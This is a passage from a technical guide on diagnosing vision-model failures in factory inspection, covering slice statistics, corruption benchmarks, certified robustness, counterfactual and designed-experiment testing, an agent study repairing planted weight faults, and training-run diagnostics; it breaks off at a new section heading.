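On the detection half of Apple's benchmark, HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices and GH-ESD returned 102. Of HiBug2's slices, 36% matched one of the experts' hypotheses, and together the slices covered 71% of those hypotheses. For GH-ESD, the figures were 74% and 90%. An engineer checking every slice would therefore find about 2,350 irrelevant ones from HiBug2 and about 27 from GH-ESD. The language model that judged the matches had also generated GH-ESD's hypotheses. This may have favoured GH-ESD, but probably not enough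 to explain so large a difference.

Small slices produce many chance results, though not every irrelevant slice is one. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of every kind of picture has no weak spot, yet it would make four or more errors in 1.3% of ten-picture slices. Among 3,000 such slices, about 38 would have an observed error rate of at least 40%. HiBug2's minimum of ten pictures per slice keeps the search fast but does not protect against chance results.

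The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 3,666 tests, 5% becomes 0.0014%, and many real weaknesses would go undetected. Most researchers instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the slices they flag. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses this approach to flag groups for which a model performs worse by more than a set tolerance. With a limit of 10%, about 90% of the flagged groups should exceed the tolerance. This suits diagnosis, where investigating a few false alarms is acceptable.

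The usual way to control this rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each slice, the program calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the slice were no worse than average. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with a limit of k × 0.05 / m, where m is the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that slice and all those before it. With 3,666 tests, the limit for position 300 is 0.0041. If the 300th p-value is below that and no later one is within its limit, the program flags 300 slices, of which no more than 15 are expected to be false alarms.

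Slices overlap, so their p-values are related. "Night" and "night, rain" share pictures, so a chance run of errors in those pictures affects both. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version remains valid for any such relationship, but for 3,666 tests its limits are almost nine times stricter. With both versions, an engineer must fix the number of tests in advance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes Slice Finder, a tool for tabular data, which uses alpha-investing instead. This method starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses part of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery, so the engineer can keep testing new slices.

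Searching one set of pictures and testing on another also helps. *SubROC* (2025) searches one part of the data for weak groups and tests only the best candidates on the rest. For each candidate, it draws 1,000 random groups of the same size and class mix and counts how many score as badly. The p-value cannot fall much below 0.001, which is far too coarse for thousands of tests but sufficient for a few dozen. Testing on separate pictures also gives a less biased error rate, because the groups that look worst in a search look that way partly by chance.

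The second set must not be the locked test set, which the team still needs to judge the repair. Dividing the remaining pictures leaves few for confirmation, only about ten from a slice of 20. If the model fails on four of these ten, the Wilson interval for its error rate runs from 17% to 69%. For rare conditions, the team usually has to collect more pictures before it can say how serious the weakness is.

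### Conditions missing from the evaluation data

None of these methods can measure errors under conditions that are missing from the evaluation data. If the data contain no pictures of snow, no cluster will form around snow, no snow tag will have an error rate, and a hypothesis about snow cannot be tested. The methods can also miss failures under conditions that appear in only a few pictures. For example, HiBug2 drops a slice with nine pictures even if the model fails on all nine. *GH-ESD* acknowledges that purely statistical analysis may miss failures that are rare in the data, and that generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

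The list of tags can also omit a condition that appears in the pictures, like the bluish coolant film on the housings. For this reason, Gannamaneni and colleagues limit their search to missed objects. To explain false alarms, they would need tags for almost anything a detector might mistake for a pedestrian.

HiBug2 can suggest slices beyond the evaluation data. One method takes a known error slice and replaces a tag with the most similar one, for example "rain" with "snow". The other asks GPT which combinations of tags are likely to cause trouble. Chen and colleagues tested such predictions on the model they had diagnosed for each task:

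| Method | Image classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a tag | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |
| Asking GPT | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |

The figures show how far performance on the predicted slices fell below overall performance. Both methods found difficult conditions in all three tasks, but they can only recombine tags already on the list. The team also needs pictures of a predicted slice to confirm that the model fails on it.

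## Testing with altered and generated images

When test images lack a certain condition, engineers can sometimes create it by altering existing images or generating new ones. For example, if a plant has no images of its housings under a failing lamp, engineers can darken the images it does have with a few lines of code. They then need to know the right answer for each new image and whether it resembles what the camera would have recorded.

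### Tests that need no new labels

If a change should not affect the answer, nobody has to label the altered picture. A cracked housing is still cracked in a slightly darker picture, so a model that switches from "cracked" to "sound" is wrong about one of the two pictures. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, which checks how two outputs relate without requiring the correct value of either.

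The plant can run such a test on ordinary production pictures. Suppose it blurs 10,000 of them slightly and the model's answer changes on 300. Exactly one answer in each of these 300 pairs is wrong, so the error rates on the original and blurred pictures must add up to at least 3%. The test does not show which answer is wrong. It also misses every housing that the model misclassifies both times, so a model that classifies every housing as sound would pass.

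Some changes to an image should alter the output in a known way. If a program mirrors an image, a detector's boxes should move to the mirrored positions, and the program can check this with the IoU between the expected and new boxes. DeepTest, a research tool from 2018, applied the idea to networks that steer a car. It added blur, rain and fog to road images, changed their brightness and rotated them, and flagged cases where the steering angle changed too much.

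A strong enough alteration changes the correct answer. Heavy blur can erase a hairline crack, leaving "sound" as the only reasonable answer. The team can find this limit by showing altered images to its inspectors and noting when they start to miss cracks. It should also base the alterations on its table of conditions, for example by measuring how much darker the image gets when one of two lamps fails.

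### Corruption benchmarks

Researchers call such changes corruptions. Common ones imitate particular faults:

| Change | What the program does | Possible cause in use |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | averages each pixel with its neighbours | lens out of focus, moving part |
| Noise | adds a random amount to each pixel | short exposure in poor light |
| Brightness | adds the same amount to every pixel | ageing lamp, new exposure setting |
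| Rotation | moves the pixels and interpolates between them | loose camera mount |
| Weather | blends in simulated fog, frost or snow | outdoor camera |

ImageNet-C, published in 2019, applied 15 corruptions at five strengths each to ImageNet photographs. The photographs kept their labels, so researchers could measure accuracy as well as changes in a model's predictions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits this dataset with making synthetic corruptions a standard robustness test. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) lists similar datasets for driving research, KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, which came with 27 kinds of degradation for 3D object detectors.

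Newer detectors still lose accuracy on corrupted images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on COCO photographs with mixed corruptions. The mAP of all four fell steadily as the corruptions grew stronger, with similarly shaped curves. Corruptions from robustness benchmarks generally hurt detection more than distortions meant to imitate ordinary variation in picture quality, so these benchmarks may overstate how much accuracy a plant would lose when image quality drops slightly.

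The most harmful corruption also depends on the camera. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), a study of infrared detectors, noise did more harm on a dataset whose pictures were already poor. Contrast changes seemed to matter more than they do for colour pictures because infrared pictures have little contrast to lose. A good score on clean pictures does not reliably predict robustness either. *Edge Reliability Gap* cites a benchmark of VLMs in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

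These benchmarks report averages. *VisMoDAl* (2025) defines corruption robustness as average performance in common conditions, rather than worst-case performance under deliberate attack. A model can therefore score well and still fail at a particular angle or brightness.

### Proving an answer stable over a whole range

A model that passes at rotations of 1°, 2° and 3° might still fail at 2.4°. Search programs can look for the worst change instead of sampling at random. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced GeoRobust, which takes a few seconds per picture to find the worst combination of geometric changes for ResNet50, a common image classifier. But *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns against concluding that a model is robust because a search found no failure. Verification can rule out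 failures that a search missed. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verification proves a property for every input in a region, whereas a test checks one input.

The most scalable method, bound propagation, passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. For example, a neuron might receive a pixel's brightness x, compute 2x − 0.9 and apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x − 0.9 is between −0.1 and 0.3, and the neuron's output is between 0 and 0.3. The program repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible final score for "cracked" is above the highest possible final score for "sound", no brightness in the range can change the answer.

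The ranges become too wide because the program treats neurons as independent, even though many depend on the same pixel. Suppose the next layer subtracts the neuron's output from x. The ranges alone allow a result as low as 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 or as high as 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. But the neuron outputs 0.3 only when x is 0.6, so the true range is 0.3 to 0.45. If the correct answer requires a result above 0.2, the network is safe but the program cannot prove it. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

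Better methods enclose each neuron's output between two straight lines in x. Here the upper line is 1.5x − 0.6, which equals the true output at both ends of the range. The subtraction then gives at least x − (1.5x − 0.6) = 0.6 − 0.5x, which is never below 0.3, so the proof succeeds. α-CROWN, a widely used version described by Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, also adjusts the slope of the lower line to get the tightest result.

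The lines still leave a gap at every neuron whose input can be either negative or positive. Chiu and colleagues note that the number of these neurons grows rapidly with the size of the permitted change, so a proof that works for a small change often fails for a bigger one. The program can close the gap by treating x below 0.45 and x above 0.45 as separate cases, since the ReLU is a straight line in each. But 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion cases. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* states that for some networks every exact method needs time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Faster methods may return "not proved", which is not evidence of a fault.

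### Rotated and shifted pictures

Rotation is harder to handle than brightness because it moves the pixels. Each new pixel is a weighted average of up to four old ones, and the weights depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. Bounding every step of this calculation separately loses precision each time. In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented DeepG, a system from ETH Zurich that treats the whole calculation as one function of the angle. For each pixel it works as follows:

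1. It computes the pixel's value at several sampled angles.
2. It fits a straight line that lies below these values but as close to them as possible.
3. It calculates how far the true curve could dip below the line between the samples, using a limit on how steep the curve can be.
4. It lowers the line by that amount.

For one pixel of a handwritten digit, the first lower line was 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle in radians, and the corrected one was 0.97 − 0.90φ. DeepG finds an upper line in the same way and passes both lines to an ordinary verifier.

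The table compares DeepG with step-by-step ranges on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). All percentages are out of the pictures that the network classified correctly before any change. The sampling column gives the percentage that the network misclassified after at least one of 100 random changes.

| Permitted change | Sampling found an error | Proved with ranges | Proved with DeepG |
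|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation up to 30° either way | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| Digits, shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| Photographs, rotation up to 10° either way | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| Photographs, rotation up to 2° with slight shearing | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |

For 22% of the shifted digits, sampling found no error but DeepG could not prove the answer stable, so its stability is unknown. The result also depends heavily on training, as DeepG certified only 12% of the digits for a network trained in the ordinary way, compared with 77% for one trained on shifted digits and on noise chosen to cause errors. For the largest network, which had 558,000 neurons, DeepG certified 82% of the correct answers for rotations of up to 2°. However, verification took about 28 minutes per picture, and the network classified only 40% of unaltered photographs correctly.

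Later systems are much faster. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier fast enough to use during training and were the first to verify a driving network against geometric changes. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, replaced DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can compute for all pixels at once. For rotations of up to 30°, their version certified 98% of digits in 0.4 seconds each, while DeepG took 211 seconds. Some of the gain comes from hardware, because DeepG cannot use a graphics processor. Splitting the rotation range into steps of 1° instead of 6° raised the share of digits the new version certified from 86% to 98%.

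On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, Cohen and colleagues' method certified 18% of pictures for rotations of up to 5°, using a network without special geometric training. They want to verify a system that finds runways for landing aircraft, but their method handles only classification so far, and they leave object detection to future work.

Verification tools compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest's image classifiers ranged from vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters to VGG-16 with 138 million. Competing teams and other researchers proposed these networks as problems, but the tools did not always succeed at these sizes, and some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural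 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls verification an open problem. It also points out that tools and networks round their numbers, so an answer very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

A plant could use certification for a small classifier and a modest range of camera tilt. Each certificate covers only one picture, so a picture of the next housing needs its own. If a tool certifies 98 of 100 test pictures, the 95% Wilson interval for the share it would certify in production is 93% to 99%.

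### Generated counterfactual images

A generative model produces new images from a list of numbers called a latent code. It may be able to make changes that blurring or rotating an image cannot, such as adding oil to a dry housing. If it changes one property and keeps the rest the same, the result is a counterfactual image. Comparing the tested model's outputs on the original and counterfactual images measures the effect of that property.

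Wang (2024), in *Vision Model Diagnosis and Improvement Via Large Pretrained Models*, presents UMO, a method from Carnegie Mellon University that searches for the harmful property itself. An earlier method, ZOOM, needed a list of properties from the user. UMO looks for an edit to the latent code that minimises

L = L_target + 10 L_CLIP + 100 L_SSIM + L_reg

L_target is low when the tested model gives a wrong answer. L_CLIP is low when CLIP still assigns the picture to its original class. The other two terms keep the picture's structure and limit the size of the edit. When Wang removed the CLIP term in a test on a gender classifier, the edit changed the person's apparent gender, so the classifier's changed answer was not a mistake. UMO describes a successful edit by comparing the CLIP embeddings of the original and edited pictures and picking the best match from a list of attributes written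 by GPT-4.

Wang tested UMO on classifiers with planted biases. For a gender classifier trained on 10,000 smiling men, 10,000 unsmiling women, 100 unsmiling men and 100 smiling women, UMO ranked "smile" first. It also ranked lipstick first for an eyeglasses classifier with a planted link to lipstick. For an age classifier with a planted link to a fringe, it ranked brown hair first and the fringe second. Wang attributes this to a real link between brown hair and youth in the source data, where 86% of brown-haired people are labelled "young". However, most people in the dataset have that label, so the figure is weaker evidence of a link than it appears.

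A flaw in the generator can look like a flaw in the tested model. Suppose a generator was trained on pictures in which oily housings were often scratched. When engineers use it to add oil to a picture, it also adds faint scratches. The inspection model correctly reports a defect because of the scratches, but the engineers conclude that the oil caused a false alarm. UMO reduces this risk by using two kinds of generator. On a classifier of cats and dogs, the top six attributes from both generators matched, except that one listed black fur and the other grey. Agreement is weaker evidence if the generators were trained on the same pictures, because they may share a bias. Before acting on such a finding, the plant should inspect a sample of the generated pictures and photograph some real oily housings.

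### Designed experiments

Unlike UMO, which searches freely, the SDRS method in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) varies named factors according to a plan, as agricultural and industrial researchers do in physical experiments. It requires a generator that can set each factor separately, such as a 3D rendering program.

Testing every combination soon takes too many pictures. A fractional design uses a balanced selection. With three factors of two values each, four pictures can replace eight:

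| Picture | Light | Surface | Camera | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dim | dry | new | 0.1 |
| 2 | bright | dry | old | 0.1 |
| 3 | dim | oily | old | 0.1 |
| 4 | bright | oily | new | 0.9 |

Each value occurs twice, and each pair of values from different factors occurs once. The average loss is 0.5 with the new camera and 0.1 with the old one, but the camera may not be the cause. If the model fails only when bright light reflects off oil, these four pictures would give the same result, because the only picture with both bright light and oil also uses the new camera. Testing the other four combinations would show which explanation is correct.

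Sarkar states that eight pictures, for example, can keep the effects of five two-valued factors separate, but this holds only if no two factors interact. A standard design that also separates these effects from all interactions between two factors needs 16 pictures. The experiments did not test whether as few as eight pictures are enough, because Sarkar used 5,000 balanced pictures for one audit and 400 for the other.

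SDRS then applies analysis of variance to the losses. For each factor it computes

F = variation between groups / variation within groups

Suppose three pictures of dry housings have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three of oily housings have losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The group averages are 0.2 and 0.6, and the overall average is 0.4. The variation between groups is 6 × 0.2² = 0.24, which stays at 0.24 when divided by the number of groups minus one. Within the groups, the squared distances from the group average add up to 0.04. Dividing this by the number of pictures minus the number of groups, 4, gives 0.01. F is the ratio of the two results, 0.24 / 0.01 = 24. A value near 1 would mean that the factor makes no visible difference. The program corrects the significance tests for the number of factors.

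SDRS distinguishes coverage gaps from shortcuts. A coverage gap exists if the model does clearly worse on factor values that were rare or absent in training. A shortcut exists if there is no coverage gap but a factor that should be irrelevant has a significant F. More varied pictures should close a coverage gap. For a shortcut, the generator produces pairs of pictures that differ only in the irrelevant factor, and training can add a penalty when the model represents the two differently.

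Sarkar tested this on dSprites, a set of computer-generated images of simple shapes that covers every combination of five factors. The model's task was to classify the shape. The 30,000 training images showed each shape only at certain horizontal positions and included only a few of the 40 orientations.

| Factor | Number of values | F before repair | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 219.7 | none, because shape is the answer |
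| Orientation | 40 | 45.9 | coverage gap |
| Size | 6 | 5.8 | none |
| Horizontal position | 32 | 2.1 | shortcut |
| Vertical position | 32 | 1.5 | none |

The audit labelled both planted faults correctly. But size and vertical position were also statistically significant, so under the written rule they should have counted as shortcuts too. The low F for horizontal position points to a weakness in the method. In a balanced test, a model that names the shape purely from its position is right for a third of the shapes at every position. Its average loss is therefore the same everywhere, and F stays near 1 despite this shortcut. Sarkar acknowledges that the analysis examines factors one at a time and that strong interactions may require a larger design.

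To correct the two faults, Sarkar added 3,000 targeted pictures. Accuracy on separate test pictures rose from 49.9% to 79.0%, or to 75.1% with the penalty. Although the audit had explained the failure, adding the same number of pictures from the full balanced range worked better in this experiment. Accuracy reached 82.4% with a random sample and 85.1% with domain randomization, which deliberately varies all irrelevant factors. Sarkar treats these two results as ideal references because the pictures come from the complete range, but a team with a generator that can set every factor could draw such a sample without any diagnosis.

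A second experiment used generated scenes in which the model had to outline objects. The repair raised the mean IoU from 0.948 to 0.998 with the penalty and to 0.9995 without it, while random scenes reached 1.000. The penalty also had a side effect:

| Factor | F before repair | F after repair with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| Light intensity | 10.3 | 97.6 |
| Hidden objects | 5.9 | 2.6 |
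| Light direction | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 |
| Object material | 1.5 | 0.1 |

As the model became less sensitive to the background, it became more sensitive to camera angle and light intensity. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that the model reuses the freed capacity for other irrelevant cues. F is a ratio, so its large values do not mean large errors. When a model makes almost no mistakes, a tiny but regular difference between camera angles can produce a high F.

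Sarkar also tested how a flawed generator affects the audit. In one version of a generator, changing the drawing style also changed the object's size, making it 30% larger for "rough" and 21% smaller for "sketchy". The F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, and the F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. Sarkar could recognise the flaw by comparing the two versions, but a team with only the flawed one would probably conclude that the model relies on style.

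### A stronger model as the tester

SDRS examines only the factors that its generator exposes. Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *VisionPsy-Nano*, from the company Tether, use a stronger model to come up with tests instead. They were improving a VLM with 460 million parameters, small enough for a phone, and used Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger VLM, as its teacher. The method generates questions about existing pictures, not new pictures. In each round:

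1. The program samples 21 pictures, favouring sources on which the small model has often failed but still visiting the others.
2. The teacher reads a catalogue of known weaknesses and writes up to four questions per picture that target them.
3. The small model answers, and the teacher grades the answers while looking at the picture.
4. The teacher uses the 40 most recent failures to rewrite the catalogue.

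The catalogue started with 13 weaknesses that people had suggested. Over 300 rounds, the teacher tested the small model on 18,148 questions and added 24 weaknesses, including mixing up table rows and giving nonsense answers to simple sums. It also made the original entries more specific, noting for example that the small model read "35%" as "39". Of the 17,811 graded answers, 78% were wrong or partly wrong, but the questions targeted weak spots, so this figure does not measure the model's normal error rate.

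All 24 new weaknesses appeared by round 51, and another 10,872 graded questions added none. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that a few dozen rounds are enough for a stable diagnosis, but the timing of the discoveries calls for some caution. The teacher found ten weaknesses by round 19, nothing new until round 41, and then 14 more by round 51. A team that stopped at round 40 because no new weaknesses were appearing would have missed more than half of them. The later period without discoveries was much longer, but it shows only that this teacher had stopped finding new weaknesses. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that the catalogue omits failures the teacher cannot detect.

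Another experiment tested whether the diagnosis improves training. Training on data aimed at the weaknesses raised the document-reading score from 70.9 to 72.5, while training on an equal amount of random data lowered it to 70.3. In the other three areas, the targeted data changed the score by at most 0.2 points. The finished model gained 7.4 points across 17 benchmarks, but 6.4 of these came from general training before the diagnosis began.

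## Tracing a failure to the data, the training or the deployment

A confirmed error slice shows where a model fails but not why. The model may have learned from unsuitable images, its training may have gone wrong, or someone may have damaged a good model while moving it to the factory computer. These causes need different repairs. For example, adding images of cracked housings will not help if the camera program swaps red and blue.

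### A procedure for separating the causes

Suppose the plant's model missed 2% of the cracks in the test set but misses 15% on the line. The team can work through four checks, starting with the quickest:

1. Compare the deployed system with the original model. The team saves a few hundred pictures from the line and runs them through both, using the developers' own software for the original. If the scores differ by more than small rounding errors, the deployment is at fault. If both make the same mistakes, the team goes straight to check 3.
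2. Inspect the preprocessing and the stages after it. The team compares the picture as it enters each network, then the output of each layer, then the final answer. The fault lies just before the first difference.
3. Read the training curves, which show how the model's loss and accuracy developed during training. If the model never did well even on its own training pictures, the training run may have failed or the labels may contradict each other.
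4. Look for the responsible training images. The team first counts the training pictures that show the failing condition. If there are plenty, it searches for pictures that pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, also put the comparison with the original model first, because it locates most conversion errors directly. The comparison doesn't reveal problems with the input, such as dust on the lens, because both models receive the same poor picture and make the same mistakes. Someone therefore also has to compare pictures from the line with those in the training set. A failure can have two causes, so the team should repeat the checks after each repair.

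### Faults that arise when a model moves

A model moved to new software can break without any error message, because it still runs and returns plausible but worse answers. If nobody kept the original model, the team has to find the fault from the damaged copy alone. Li and colleagues studied this harder case by planting faults in working models and asking a language-model agent to find and undo them.

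| Place of the fault | Planted examples |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | red and blue channels swapped, brightness inverted, picture rotated by 90° |
| Stored weights | kernels flipped, axes in the wrong order, channels shuffled, neighbouring blocks exchanged, normalisation statistics reset, noise written over a few rows |
| Reading of the output | class numbers shifted by one, box coordinates in the wrong order, background score raised |

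A kernel is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that the network slides across the picture. Some programs apply it mirrored, so a converter that doesn't account for this flips every kernel. Normalisation statistics are the means and variances that some layers record during training and later use to rescale their input.

The agent could change only the weights, even when the fault was in the preprocessing, but changing the weights can be enough to compensate for such a fault. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes 2x + 0.1 from a pixel's brightness x, and a faulty program delivers 1 − x instead of x. Changing the neuron's formula to −2x + 2.1 restores the original result. A flipped kernel is even easier to repair, because flipping it again restores it.

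The agent was Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. It received the weights, a small pool of pictures, some of them labelled, and a tool for running the vision model. It could make at most 50 forward calls, each of which passes up to 200 pictures (500 in classification) through the model. It had no copy of the original and could not retrain anything. At the end it submitted a verdict, a diagnosis and an edit to the weights. Li and colleagues then measured the result on a locked test set:

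recovery = (score after the edit − score with the fault) / (original score − score with the fault)

If a fault lowers a score from 78 to 38 and the edit raises it to 74, the recovery is 36/40, or 0.9. A model counted as repaired if its recovery was at least 0.8.

| Test | Faulted models | Repaired | Fault missed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, agent told that a fault exists | 42 | 41 | 1 |
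| Classification, agent not told | 24 | 14 | 4 |
| Vision transformer, with and without extra statistics | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Segmentation, single faults | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Segmentation, weak, combined or disguised faults | 18 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Segmentation, unpublished weights | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Segmentation, unfamiliar faults | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 162 | 123 | 12 |

The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulted models, or 76%. Excluding the first test, in which it knew that something was wrong, it repaired 82 of 120, or 68%. It edited none of the 21 sound models it examined, but the true rate of unnecessary edits could still be as high as about 13%. No edit noticeably harmed any model. Fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished model a little further, was riskier. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of sound classifiers on the labelled pictures, accuracy fell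 by 1.9 to 13 percentage points.

### How the agent found the faults

Normalisation statistics gave the agent a record of what each layer's input looked like during training. For each layer, it could pass some pictures through the model and compute

d = median over channels of |ln(measured variance / stored variance)|

If the two variances agree, d is 0. If the measured variance is twice the stored one, d is ln 2, or about 0.69. The fault is probably near the first layer whose d falls outside the range of the layers before it.

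Another clue was the sum of the classifier's biases. A detector's classifier adds a constant, called a bias, to the score of each class. For every training example, the gradient for these biases is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Both add up to 1, so the gradient adds up to 0. With the usual training methods, the sum of the biases therefore stays close to its starting value near zero. In the detectors whose background score Li and colleagues had raised by 6, the biases added up to 6.03. Two of the three agents noticed this and removed the excess without using any labels.

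In one segmentation test, the team flipped the kernels of six layers and then recalculated the statistics so that no layer looked abnormal. The agents still repaired all three models, but they used 47 or 48 of their 50 calls. They detected that the weights in one part of the network had a reversed spatial pattern compared with the other parts.

The success of a repair depended more on the diagnosis than on the edit. The agent repaired the failure in 115 of the 124 runs where it correctly identified both the mechanism and the location, in 8 of the 25 where its diagnosis was partly correct, and in none of the 13 where it was wrong. A language model judged the diagnoses, and a second model gave the same verdict on 154 of the 156 it checked.

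### Where the agent failed

All 12 missed faults were in models without reliable stored statistics on their normal activity. Nine were in a vision transformer, which stores no such statistics. When Li and colleagues supplied them, the agent repaired 8 of 12 transformers, up from 4, and its missed faults fell from 4 to 0. The other three misses were in the detector, whose stored statistics do not match its activity. Recalculating them in a fault-free detector lowered its average precision from 0.38 to about 0.12. The agents repaired none of the three detectors with flipped kernels. In two of them, the fault lowered average precision by 5 and 9 points, but the agents attributed the loss to chance because they had only 200 labelled images to measure it on.

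Some faults were easy to locate but hard to undo. To repair shuffled channels, the agent had to work out the correct order of 256 channels, and it sometimes got around this by switching off the damaged part of the network. It could not fully restore reset statistics in the detector because the originals came from training images it did not have. Recovery for this fault reached 0.59 to 0.72.

A large fault can also hide a small one. In 15 runs, the model had both shuffled channels and a single flipped kernel. On ResNet-50, two of three agents found and repaired both faults. In the other 12 runs, on the vision transformer and the segmentation model, no agent found the flipped kernel, because the loss that remained after the bigger fault looked like noise.

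### Agent or script

To find out whether an ordinary program could have done the same job, Li and colleagues wrote a script after the main tests, drawing on the agents' solutions and what they had learned about the fault types. The script uses the statistics to pick suspicious layers, then tries a fixed list of corrections, such as flipping kernels or reordering colour channels. It keeps a correction only if the score rises by at least one point on both halves of the labelled pictures.

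| Test | Faulted models | Repaired by script | Repaired by agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, fault types the script covers | 33 | 23 | 26 |
| Detection, fault types the script covers | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Segmentation, unfamiliar faults | 15 | 4 | 15 |

On the 48 segmentation and detection models with familiar faults, the script repaired 30 and the agent 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The script also repaired a detector with six flipped layers that the agent had failed to repair. But the agent worked without a list of fault types, which gave it an advantage on five new types, including a layer with reversed signs and pairs of exchanged classes. It correctly diagnosed all 15 models with these faults, using a median of four forward calls.

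This last comparison favours the agent because the team deliberately chose faults that the script did not cover. Adding five more corrections would let the script repair them too. On two of the five types, ordinary fine-tuning also recovered about 90% of the lost score. All the faults in the study were artificial and tidy, and each condition had only three examples, so the results provide little evidence about messier damage in a real plant.

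Li and colleagues derive the following rule:

- If the original model is available, compare with it and use neither an agent nor a script.
- If the kind of fault is known, use a script, which takes seconds to minutes and gives the same result every time.
- Use an agent if the cause is unknown, the model has a trustworthy record of its normal activity, the fault has probably rearranged the weights without destroying information, and a harmful edit would be costly.
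- Do not rely on an agent's "no fault found" if the model lacks such a record and the loss of accuracy is small enough to be chance.

A plant can combine agents and scripts by letting an agent investigate a new kind of failure once and then adding the check the agent used to a script.

### Reading the training run

If the original model makes the same mistakes as the deployed one, the next thing to check is the training run. During training, the program computes a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the next change. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, multiplying the gradient by a factor at each layer. If each of 20 layers halves the gradient, only about a millionth of it reaches the first layer, whose weights then barely change. If each layer multiplies it by 1.5, it grows more than 3,000-fold and the weights change erratically.

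The tool AutoTrainer (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) checks for these two problems and three others during training. It reports most of them only if training accuracy is also still low.

| Problem | Symptom | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing gradients | gradients shrink from layer to layer until the first layers barely change | 45 of 48 |
| Exploding gradients | gradients grow from layer to layer or become too large to compute | 50 of 54 |
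| Dead units | at least 70% of neurons have a gradient of zero | 24 of 24 |
| Unstable loss | the loss repeatedly swings by more than 0.03 | 30 of 30 |
| Slow convergence | accuracy changes by less than 0.01 from one step to the next | 160 of 160 |

A dead unit is a neuron whose ReLU outputs zero for every picture. Its gradient is then zero too, so training cannot revive it.

When AutoTrainer detects a problem, it applies the first remedy on its list for that problem and restarts training. If the same problem returns, it tries the next one. The remedies include a different activation function, added normalisation layers, a cap on the gradients and a new learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Replacing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, fixed slow convergence in 147 of 160 cases, and a new learning rate fixed the other 13.

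Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on 495 models, of which 262 had training problems. It detected all 316 problems without a false alarm and repaired 309. The researchers set the detection thresholds using 100 models, probably from the same collection, so the tool may make some errors on new models. Average accuracy among the repaired models rose from 32% to 80%. Monitoring made healthy runs about 1% longer, while repaired runs took 2.2 times as long on average because they had to start again.

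A model counted as repaired if the symptom disappeared, whether or not its accuracy improved. Six of the 255 repaired models ended up slightly less accurate, the worst falling from 82.0% to 80.5%. On CIFAR-10, the hardest image set in the test, repaired models averaged only 67% accuracy. The other data were handwritten digits, two sets of artificial points and two text collections, all far simpler than a driving dataset. DeepDiagnosis, which followed in 2022, monitors training in a similar way.

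Training can also fail by chance. Zhang and colleagues trained one network 100 times with identical settings, and dead units severely impaired it in 80 runs. Average accuracy was 11% in those runs and 85% in the other 20. Engineers who get a bad model should therefore repeat the training with a different random start before blaming the data.

AutoTrainer monitors overall accuracy, so a curve that looks perfect can hide an error slice, as an average test score can. The team can plot the slice separately. If the loss on training pictures of oily housings stays high while the loss on other pictures falls, the labels there may be inconsistent or the cracks too faint to see. If both losses fall but the model still fails on new pictures of oily housings, the training pictures probably do not represent the new ones well.

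### Estimating the influence of one training image

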